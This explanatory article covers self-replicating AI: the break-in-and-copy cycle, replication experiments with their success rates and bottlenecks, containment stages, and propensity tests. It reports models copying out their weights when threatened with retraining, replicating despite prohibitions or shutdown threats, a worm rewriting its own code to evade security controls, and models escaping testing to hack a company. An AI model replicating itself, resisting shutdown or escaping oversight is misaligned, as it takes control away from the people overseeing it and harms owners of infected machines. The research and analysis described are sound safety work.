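# Self-replicating AI: can it be contained, and what must be understood first?

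## What is a self-replicating AI, and what would it mean to contain or understand one?

A self-replicating AI is an AI system that can set up a working copy of itself, or of another AI model, on a new computer without human help. If each copy can do the same, the copies can multiply with nobody in charge of them. Computer worms, which are programs that spread between machines without any action by a user, have done something similar since the 1980s. A conventional worm has a fixed set of methods and stops where they fail, but an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine and look for a way in. Researchers demonstrated the whole process in a laboratory in 2026. Since then, people have argued about whether it is realistic to prevent replication, slow it, remove the copies, or study replicators early so that stronger ones are less of a surprise.

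In October 2026 Daniel Freeman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that replicators are coming whatever we do. The same month Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices, where no central switch could turn them off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quoted the company's advice to harden systems against replicators and also prepare for a world "where they are here to stay". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

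This disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what counts as replication, so it helps to start with the parts of an AI system.

### What there is to copy

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 119 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary laptop drive and would take about 15 minutes to send over a gigabit connection.

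Running the model to produce output is called inference. Besides disk space, inference requires enough fast memory to hold the weights and a great deal of arithmetic, usually done on graphics processors (GPUs). This model needs two data-centre GPUs, which rent for $5–8 an hour. A smaller related model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on one, for $1–2 an hour.

On their own, weights only turn text into more text. To act as an agent, the model needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back and keeps notes. The agent also has a prompt, the written instructions that set its task.

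OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without its developer's involvement. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running.

### The replication cycle

The fullest public demonstration comes from a team at the research group Palisade. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat replication as hacking plus copying, where copying means moving the weights, the harness and the prompt. Spelled out, the cycle goes like this:

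1. The agent finds a machine that it can reach, that has a security flaw, and that has enough memory and disk space to run a model.
2. It gains access, with enough control over the machine to install software.
3. It installs a model, either by sending the weights across from the machine it is already on or by downloading them from a public site.
4. It starts the model and checks that the copy answers.
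5. It hands the copy a harness and a prompt, and the copy goes back to the first step.

The fifth step makes the system a replicator. Without it, the system breaks into one machine and installs one unauthorised copy, which harms the victim but doesn't spread further. Air and colleagues therefore kept two scores, one for whether the new copy answered requests, which counted as a successful run, and one for whether that copy could attack the next machine. In their most complete trial, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. Copies of it then spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time, until the team stopped the experiment.

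The trial left out most of the first step. The team prepared the three target machines, each with one easy flaw and no defences, and gave every copy a known address for its next target. They suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs. Earlier work left out more. For example, a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues gave the agent access to the second machine from the start. "Self-replication" in a headline can refer to almost any part of this cycle, so it helps to check which part the experiment tested.

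### Three kinds of replicator

The simplest case of self-replicating AI is a system that copies its own weights to another machine. Once the transfer finishes, the copy depends on nothing outside that machine. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype along these lines by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It is a virus that uses infected computers' GPUs to run the model that plans the next infection.

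An agent can also install a different model from the one it runs on. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, leading commercial models in early 2026, have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of attempts, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, attacking the same target, did so in 19%. After the first generation, an outbreak that began this way would continue at the pace of the installed model.

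The lightest kind of replicator copies its instructions, notes and harness to a new machine, but not its model. The copy keeps sending requests to a company's model over the internet, so almost any computer can host it. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a related kind of replicator, a piece of text that spread between AI-powered applications by getting each one to pass it on. Every copy of the agent needs a working account with the company, which the company can close. But if an open-weight model can follow the instructions well enough, the agent can switch to one, no longer need the account, and become a heavier kind of replicator.

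Kurtzer's objection looks stronger in this light than it might at first. In Anthropic's network test, none of the emulated devices could hold the model that was managing the spread, so the researchers kept it on a separate server. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman stated this limit themselves. A population like that depends on one server, and unplugging it would stop the spread. The warning concerns a small model capable enough to manage the spread from the device itself.

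### Adaptation, and whether a system tries

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) in 2023. It covers a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and adjust to new circumstances, all without human control. Zhou and Freeman use the term for a model "deploying and propagating itself without human control" and say that better models are making this longstanding concern more realistic.

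Replication and adaptation are separate abilities. A conventional worm copies itself but can't adjust when someone patches the flaw it relies on, while an agent may solve new problems on one machine without ever copying anything. The Palisade agents did some of both. They worked out which flaw each target had, and in a minority of runs they chose, unprompted, to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. But none of them had to pay for anything or survive an administrator's attempts to delete it, so ARA in METR's sense requires a good deal more than these experiments showed.

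A second distinction is between capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, and propensity, whether it tries. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined the task in 77 of its first 124 runs and produced 9 working copies in the other 47. Its success rate was 19% excluding refusals, which is an estimate of capability, and 7% across all runs, which also reflects how often it was willing to try.

A refusal rate measures only how a model responds to an order. There is less evidence on whether models try to replicate without one, and the results depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite experiments designed to provoke replication. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models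 they tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Current models seem to attempt replication only when something provokes them, though it's hard to say how strongly ordinary use might do so by accident.

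When a criminal group or a state deliberately launches an AI worm, the humans supply the motive and the model needs only the capability. They can choose an open-weight model and train it further to stop refusing. An agent acting on its own initiative faces more obstacles. If it runs on a company's servers, it must first get its weights out or find a substitute model, and then find hardware to run it on. Air and colleagues therefore treat the deliberate launch and the rogue agent as separate threat models. The distinction may not last long after an outbreak begins, because a worm whose makers have lost interest or control leaves defenders with much the same problem as an agent that nobody launched.

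### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News coverage in 2026 grouped several of these events under phrases like "rogue AI". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do. Breaking out means an agent gets past the limits of the environment meant to contain it. One incident involved both. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the episode as models escaping internal testing (a breakout) and hacking a company (a break-in).

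Sourbut regards the other two as still hypothetical, though perhaps near. Taken literally, "full escape" means that a model is running somewhere its developer can't reach, and "insider infiltration" means that an AI system uses its legitimate access to an organisation against that organisation.

Replication does not correspond to any single item on this list. The Palisade agents broke into computers and copied themselves, but they did not escape, because the researchers had launched them to break in and replicate. Replicating an open-weight model does not require an escape either, because its developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

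### Containment has three stages

In the July reports, "containment" meant the barriers around a test environment. For replicators, it has to have the broader sense of measures that prevent, slow or reverse the spread of copies outside human control. Eradication, the removal of every working copy, is the most demanding form of containment. Whether containment is possible depends a great deal on when someone attempts it.

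Before a model is released, its developer controls the weights. The developer can secure them, restrict what the model's agents can reach, test for replication and decline to publish. None of these measures is certain to work, as the Hugging Face attack suggests, but it is clear who is responsible for containing the model and where its weights are. By contrast, the models that completed Palisade's full cycle are already free to download, and nobody can recall them. If Freeman's remark means that somebody will eventually set one of these models loose, it is difficult to dispute. It applies much less to models stronger than those now public, because somebody can still decide whether to publish them.

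During early spread there are a few copies, and defenders can in principle find and wipe each one if they notice in time. Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes and compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Ten days would allow at least 240 rounds of copying, though the replicator would run out of suitable machines long before then. The shortage of exposed servers with the right GPUs probably does more to make early containment feasible today than the speed of any defender. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on small devices to take days to double. At two days per doubling, one copy would become only 32 in ten days. That would give defenders more time, but the replicator could spread to far more machines.

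Once copies are established on many kinds of machine in many countries, eradicating them looks much harder, because one surviving copy can start the growth again. METR argued in 2024 that such a population might evade shutdown altogether. It might still be possible to keep their numbers low, and to keep them off the machines that matter most.

Freeman's remark is therefore about the first stage, while "here to stay" is about the third. Someone could agree that replicators will appear and still expect defenders to clear each outbreak while it is small.

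### Understanding as a response

As a response to self-replicating AI, understanding means knowing how replicators spread, change and behave well enough to predict them and choose what to do. It would include knowing how fast they copy themselves on real networks, whether copies still follow the original instructions after many generations, and what they do when someone starts deleting them.

Research to understand self-replicating AI competes with containment for money and for the few researchers who can build these experiments and run them safely. People who think an outbreak is certain see prevention as wasted effort and think it is urgent to learn what is coming. Those who think prevention can work see building replicators for study as adding to the danger, especially when a team publishes its experimental set-up, as Palisade did.

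It is hard to contain a self-replicating AI well without knowing what limits it. The Palisade runs help by showing where attempts failed, which the overall success rates don't show. Of the 47 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B accepted the task, 30 gained full control of the target, but in only 12 did the second agent, which was responsible for the copying, locate the model's files. This was the largest loss at any stage, and it came from clumsy delegation between the two agents, which a better harness or the next model could fix. The low overall success rate therefore offers defenders little reassurance, because it depends on a weakness that is likely to disappear. The scarcity of exposed GPU servers also limits replication, and the people who run those servers can help preserve that limit.

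Containment also helps researchers understand a self-replicating AI. They can only watch one for many generations on a network it can't leave. In a real outbreak, every measure that lengthens the doubling time gives them longer to observe the copies while they are still few.

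## How much of the replication cycle can AI systems complete today?

In laboratory networks, AI agents can complete the whole cycle, from breaking into a machine to starting a copy that attacks the next one. So far they have done this only on undefended machines that researchers deliberately made vulnerable, and almost always because they were instructed to. The experiments grew harder in stages between 2024 and 2026, and their success rates mean little unless you know what each team gave the agent at the start.

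### The first tests gave the agent access

A group at Fudan University published replication experiments in December 2024 and a larger set in March 2025. In the March paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) connected 32 open-weight models to a simple harness and told each one to replicate itself. They left out models that run only on a company's servers, because the company could stop any copy of such an agent by cutting off its access to the model.

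The agent received a passkey with its instructions and had to exchange it for access to a fresh container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer). It then had to move its weights (the learned numbers, or parameters, that make up the model) and harness there, install some software that the team had deliberately left off the list of requirements, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if both were running in the new container and answered requests. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

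Each of the 32 models made ten attempts, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The two best, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in 70% of their attempts. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range PC, succeeded in 30%. Success rates correlated at about 0.69 with average scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general skills, and only models that scored above 39 replicated. If that relationship holds, models will get better at replication as their general abilities improve, even if nobody trains them for it.

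OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own models, which were stronger on most public rankings but completed only a few replication-related tasks. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' harnesses had failed to bring out what the models could do, but they couldn't check because the companies had published too little about the harnesses. Later experiments support the view that the harness matters a great deal. Still, the Fudan agents had an easy start, because the prompt included a passkey and a machine was already available to them.

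RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, scores the parts of the replication cycle separately. Its tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. An agent with a one-in-fifteen chance of success on each attempt would score about 50%. Completing the parts in a row is also harder than completing them separately. An agent with an even chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 6% of the time.

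In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded the evidence for eight dangerous properties of AI systems. Autonomous replication got the lowest grade, "speculative", because the two studies they assessed, Fudan's and RepliBench, gave conflicting evidence. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. No agent in either study broke into a machine, copied itself there and had the copy carry on. Both of the main 2026 experiments were designed to test whether agents could do all three.

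### Palisade's test joined hacking to copying

In the Palisade experiments of May 2026, the agent had to gain access to its target by itself. In most runs, Air and colleagues set up two containers on one GPU server, joined by an isolated network. The agent ran in one container, and a web application with a single planted flaw ran in the other. The team wrote four of these applications, each with a different common type of flaw. The agent received one prompt, which gave the target's address and told it to break in, find login details and install a copy. It had ordinary command-line tools and got no human help after the prompt.

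The team scored each run against eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in: finding the application, getting a username and password, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: locating the model's files, moving the weights across, starting the model, and getting an answer from it. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, with 22 versions of the prompt. These are the results against the first target:

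| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
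| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model that the team had placed on the starting machine, not copies of themselves. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up. Read that way, the rise from 6% to 81% between May 2025 and February 2026 is a forecast for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

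The milestones show that this improvement came from systems administration, not hacking. The models got better at moving a file of more than 100 gigabytes, installing the software that runs it and fixing whatever went wrong. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got an answer from the copy in 2. Claude Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its runs, started a model in 26 and got an answer in only 6. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29.

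This affects how much weight to give the most common objection to the study, that the flaws were planted. The applications had no firewall, rate limits or intrusion detection, and each one stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. The hacking test was easy enough that a model from May 2025 already had a perfect score, so the results are very weak evidence about whether an agent could get into a well-run company. The copying half is more realistic, because installing a large model on an unfamiliar server is much the same job however the agent got in, at least while nobody is watching the server. Air and colleagues similarly argue that the study's main contribution is what follows the break-in.

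Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, but under different conditions. GPT-5.4 worked alone and installed a 119-gigabyte model, while Qwen3.6-27B used a different harness, passed the copying to a second agent and had a smaller file to move. With only 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be between about 22% and 47%. The two models also failed in different ways. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 28 of its 48 runs, transferred the weights in 27 of those and got a working copy in 16. The two models may therefore not be equally capable, but Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one rented GPU, can complete the whole replication process fairly often.

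Smaller open-weight models also improved between versions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, took control in 25 of 31 runs and produced 4 copies. The team didn't train the models or tune its harnesses for the task, and it attributes many of the later failures to agents running out of working memory or file transfers timing out. This suggests the results understate what these models could do. They also understate what today's models can do, because the newest commercial model tested dates from March 2026.

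Another objection, that the agents were following orders, bears on the rogue agent but hardly on the deliberate launch.

### Copies that make copies

To test whether copies could replicate again, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful run, restarted it as the attacker and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had succeeded in 19% of non-refusing runs at the first step, succeeded in 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each copy had the same weights as the original, and nearly all could still break in. Most failures occurred during copying, as before.

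In those runs, the team's software launched the agent at each new step. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, which is harder, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16. Agents also launched their own successors in the 2-hour-41-minute chain across four countries, which ran on ordinary rented machines from three providers. The prompt contained no attack code and no information about the later targets, and each copy of Qwen3.6-27B passed it on to the next. This single successful chain shows that such replication is possible, but the success rate can't be estimated from it.

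Multiplying 19%, 9% and 6% gives about one chance in a thousand of getting through three steps in a row on a single attempt. These odds offer little reassurance, because a real replicator can try again or try a different machine. The next experiment shows how much difference that makes.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A month after Palisade's paper, which supplied the target's address, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that had to find its own targets in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network that imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and simple internet-connected devices. They gave each machine at least one flaw. Some were documented software bugs and others were careless configurations, such as default passwords. They ran the test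 15 times, each time starting the worm on one attacking machine with no information about the network's layout, operating systems or flaws, and leaving it alone for seven days.

The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that had no extra training and fits on a single data-centre GPU. On average, it correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and installed a running copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues report that it controlled 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaw it identified. The chain of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

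WannaCry, a conventional worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a Windows flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and a patched machine was safe from it. The Toronto worm instead carries a procedure for coming up with attacks:

1. It scans the network, picks a machine and finds out what software it runs.
2. It forms a guess about the machine's weakness and drafts a plan.
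3. It checks the plan against a record of what has already failed there.
4. It acts, summarises the result and judges whether it is making progress.
5. After several failures it moves on to another guess, and eventually to another machine.

Patching one flaw closes one route, but the worm then looks for others. It also exploited weaknesses that have no standard attack, such as careless configurations, which differ from machine to machine. Averaged over machines, it succeeded about as often against these (55%) as against documented bugs (52%).

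Generated attacks are less reliable than fixed ones. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm chose the right approach but wrote faulty code, for example with a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it identified the type of weakness but couldn't find where on the machine it was. The worm still took most of the network because another copy could later try a different attack. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. The actual share of machines taken was lower because some withstood repeated attempts.

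These systems are also slow. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas a fixed exploit can spread as fast as the network carries it. The number of infected machines grew at a steady rate at first, although replication would normally make it accelerate. The network of 33 machines may have been too small for the acceleration to show.

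Guan and colleagues also set up three more machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness looked up published advisories and passed them to the model, which turned them into working attacks, so the worm did not discover the flaws itself. For two of the flaws, one document with public instructions was enough, and 28 of 40 attempts succeeded. Someone updating a conventional worm has to write and test each new attack. With this design, they mostly just need to add a document, which could leave defenders with days to install a patch where they used to have months.

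### What the seven-day runs left out

On a machine with a GPU, the worm is meant to install both the model and the harness. On weaker machines it installs only the harness, which sends requests to a model on an infected GPU machine and switches to another if that machine becomes unavailable. This lets the worm spread to devices that can't run the large model it needs.

The seven-day runs did not test the most demanding part of that arrangement, installing the model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that they had set up. They tested installation separately, on machines with real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They think the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, though it may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one GPU.

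The model also had help with copying. It kept making errors when it set up software on a new machine by itself, so the Toronto team wrote tools that package the worm, install what it needs and launch it. With those tools, 88% of the machines under the worm's control ended up running a copy. Palisade, by contrast, made the break-in easy and left the model to work out the copying. Together the two experiments cover the whole cycle, but neither required a model to do both difficult parts unaided. A criminal group could write the copying tools for a model, as the Toronto team did. An agent acting alone would need to write its own, and the Palisade results suggest that newer models are getting good at this kind of work.

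On several occasions, after a failed attempt, the agent also rewrote parts of its own code to get round a machine's security controls, which nobody had asked it to do. The researchers therefore couldn't trust the worm's own logs, so they checked each machine directly before counting it as infected. For the same reason, they enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines, where the agent had no access. A worm with fixed code can't make such changes, though these few local ones fall well short of evolution.

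Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. Every machine had a flaw and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software and nobody responding. In a real company, vulnerable machines are scattered among sound ones, and the worm would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter. It also made no effort to hide, so a monitoring team could notice its regular connections and reuse of stolen passwords. The experiment shows that a small model with a good harness can attack many different kinds of machine and keep going for a week, but the 62% figure doesn't predict how the worm would perform on a real network.

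A fully realistic test of replication may never exist. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible research may be unable to test the most dangerous properties with high realism. The only way to find out exactly how a worm does against real defenders on the open internet is to release it, so the lack of such a result reflects research ethics more than what the models can do.

### Do models replicate without an order?

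The Palisade and Toronto experiments measured AI systems' ability to replicate. There is less evidence about their tendency to do so, and much of it comes from tests whose instructions came close to asking for replication.

At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of servers under common management. The researchers told it to keep the service continuously available and warned it that the cluster might shut down some instances to save resources. An automated process then kept removing instances, including any new ones the agent started in the same place. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process didn't touch.

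Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra instance in some runs, but only seven set up a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Some models started far more instances than the job needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash went above three instances in 80% of its runs but solved the actual problem in only 20%. None of the models was newer than May 2025.

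Liu and colleagues describe the successful runs as escapes from a threat to the agent's existence. A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their instructions, which would probably have led a human engineer to set up a new deployment too. The copies also stayed on the same cluster, and making one took a single command, so the agents didn't have to break into another system or transfer any weights. The test does show that replication can occur as a step in an ordinary job. That is a real concern if companies give agents jobs like this one, and the tendency to start too many copies makes it worse.

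An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is better evidence of a propensity to replicate, because it involved breaking an explicit rule rather than following an instruction overzealously. The agent's job was to balance a service's workload, and Liu and colleagues report that a threat of shutdown could lead models to replicate despite a prohibition. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested attempted replication under pressure, but this shouldn't count as independent confirmation because the two studies share some researchers and use a similar set-up.

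In a similar earlier test, Pan and colleagues at Fudan gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a file announcing an upgrade that would permanently shut down the old system, and the agent copied itself to another machine. The prompt had asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation", which is close to an instruction to survive, although the researchers present this as replication without explicit instructions. In another scenario, they told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it whenever they stopped it. Because the agent was following an instruction, this is useful evidence that it can resist being shut down but almost no evidence that it is inclined to.

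Refusals don't settle the question either, because they vary widely between situations. In the Palisade runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never in 114 runs against the second, and 78% of the time against the third. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in a tenth. Air and colleagues found that describing the same task differently could be enough to change whether a model refused. A model's behavior seems to depend heavily on how someone presents the task, so it is hard to say that any model would or wouldn't replicate.

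### Results from the autumn of 2026

In all of these experiments, the copies have the same weights as the original or as the model that the agent installed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) points out that perfect copying rules out Darwinian evolution, because it leaves no inherited differences for selection to act on. The paper explores a different kind of replication, in which a model writes a "genome" containing the code that defines its offspring's structure, the code that trains the offspring, and the training data. Running the genome builds the offspring from scratch, and if the process works, the offspring can write the genome in turn. Most of the paper's experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, because each generation has to be trained again. Models of that size couldn't break into anything, so for now this research bears on how replicators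 might change over many generations, not on how far they can spread.

Anthropic's October experiments are closer to an immediate threat. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from end to end in simplified tests, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. In Palisade's experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model replicated in a third of its runs, but the targets were servers with data-centre GPUs, whereas Anthropic used the kind of cheap device that people plug into a television.

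## Could small models spread across household devices?

Small models could not yet spread across household devices when Anthropic published its device study on October 12, 2026, but they could already do many of the separate jobs involved. No small model spread from one real household device to the next in any of Zhou and Freeman's experiments. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning comes from combining the results of the separate experiments. Speeds are given in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

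| What the experiment tested | Model | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether cheap devices can run a capable model | Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second | The researchers installed the model, and nothing spread |
| Whether a small model can set up inference on unfamiliar hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | Succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types | Breaking in and spreading further |
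| Whether a model can copy its way across a network | GLM-5.2, a much larger model | Reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials | Breaking in, and running GLM-5.2 on the devices |
| Whether notes help later copies | Small models | Success at a set-up task rose from 45% to as much as 84% | The rest of the cycle |

### Fitting a model onto TV boxes

An Android TV box plugs into a television to play streaming video. The 15 off-brand boxes in the study cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google. Developers often compress such models by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, the weights of the 26-billion-parameter version take up:

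26 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13 billion bytes, or about 13 GB

That is more than three times the memory of one box. Four boxes have 16 GB between them, but each also needs memory for its operating system and the model's intermediate calculations. Split evenly across 15 boxes, the weights take up less than 1 GB on each, which leaves plenty of room.

The drawback is that the agent would be slow. An agent works in steps, each time writing out some reasoning and a command, then reading the result. If it writes 1,000 tokens in a step, then at 0.39 tokens per second the step takes about 2,560 seconds, or 43 minutes. The agent would finish about 34 steps a day, or fewer counting the time it spends reading results. The Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues built made hundreds of calls to its model for each target. At 43 minutes a call, 200 calls would take about six days.

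In a real outbreak the boxes would probably be in different homes, which would slow the model further. If the pieces of the model run one after another and each handover between homes takes a twentieth of a second, 15 handovers would add three-quarters of a second to each token. The speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens per second, which is a fairly small drop. A bigger problem is that every box has to stay on. If each household had a 5% chance of unplugging its box on a given day, there would be only a 46% chance that all 15 stayed on that day. The replicator could keep spare pieces on other boxes, but then it would have to take over more boxes for each working copy of the model.

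### Smaller models fit, but make more mistakes

A model that fits on one device would avoid most of these problems. The 9-billion-parameter model in the hardware experiment comes close, but at 4 bits per parameter its weights take 4.5 GB, which is too much for one of the TV boxes. The experiment tested the model's skill at setting up inference, which it can have even if the device it sets up is too small to hold it.

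The skill matters because household devices vary so much. To run inference on an unfamiliar one, an agent has to identify its processor and operating system, find compatible software, load a model and check that it answers. Zhou and Freeman say that an AI replicator, unlike a conventional worm, could do this for itself, and success on 8 of 9 types is decent evidence that it could. The variety of household devices is probably not much protection against a model like this one.

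Saxton's home test gives some idea of what fits on one device. On October 20 he put the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that runs his lights. The compressed model was a 768-megabyte file and wrote about 13 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token step would take 77 seconds instead of 43 minutes. But it passed only six of eight simple checks. When Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests about anything else, it produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB of memory, but the computer had only 3 GB to spare.

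This test used six prompts on one board, with a model from an older generation, so the score means little. It does illustrate the trade-off a replicator on cheap hardware would face. A model that fits on one device is fast but error-prone, while a more capable one needs several devices and runs very slowly. Replication is hard for error-prone models because a command that refers to something that doesn't exist can ruin an hour of earlier work.

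For now, the household devices that are easiest to break into are mostly the worst at running a model. Ordinary computers would be better hosts than TV boxes because they are much faster and many have at least 16 GB of memory, enough to run the compressed Gemma 4 on a single machine. But they also tend to get regular security updates, which off-brand TV boxes often don't.

### What happened on the eight-device network

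The network experiment came closest to self-replication. The researchers set up eight cloud computers behind a firewall, each running an emulator (software that imitates an Android device). They planted a worm on one and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, managed the spread and reached all seven other devices in four of its five trials.

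The Dispute Index reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle, so the stronger models that also completed it were presumably closed. Four successes in only five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

The test was also easier than a real attack. On each emulated device, the researchers left open a connection point (a port) that developers use for debugging, with no login required, so the worm never had to break in. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

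The other simplification affects the forecast more. GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices and ran on a separate server, so any model it installed on them must have been smaller. For the spread to continue without that server, one of these smaller models would have to do what GLM-5.2 did while running on the device where it had just been installed.

No experiment in the study combined all of these steps on real devices. Nothing spread between the real TV boxes, and the worm spread only across unsecured emulated devices, with its most capable part running elsewhere. Because small models make mistakes when they combine steps, the separate results don't show that one could complete the whole sequence.

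### Notes for later copies

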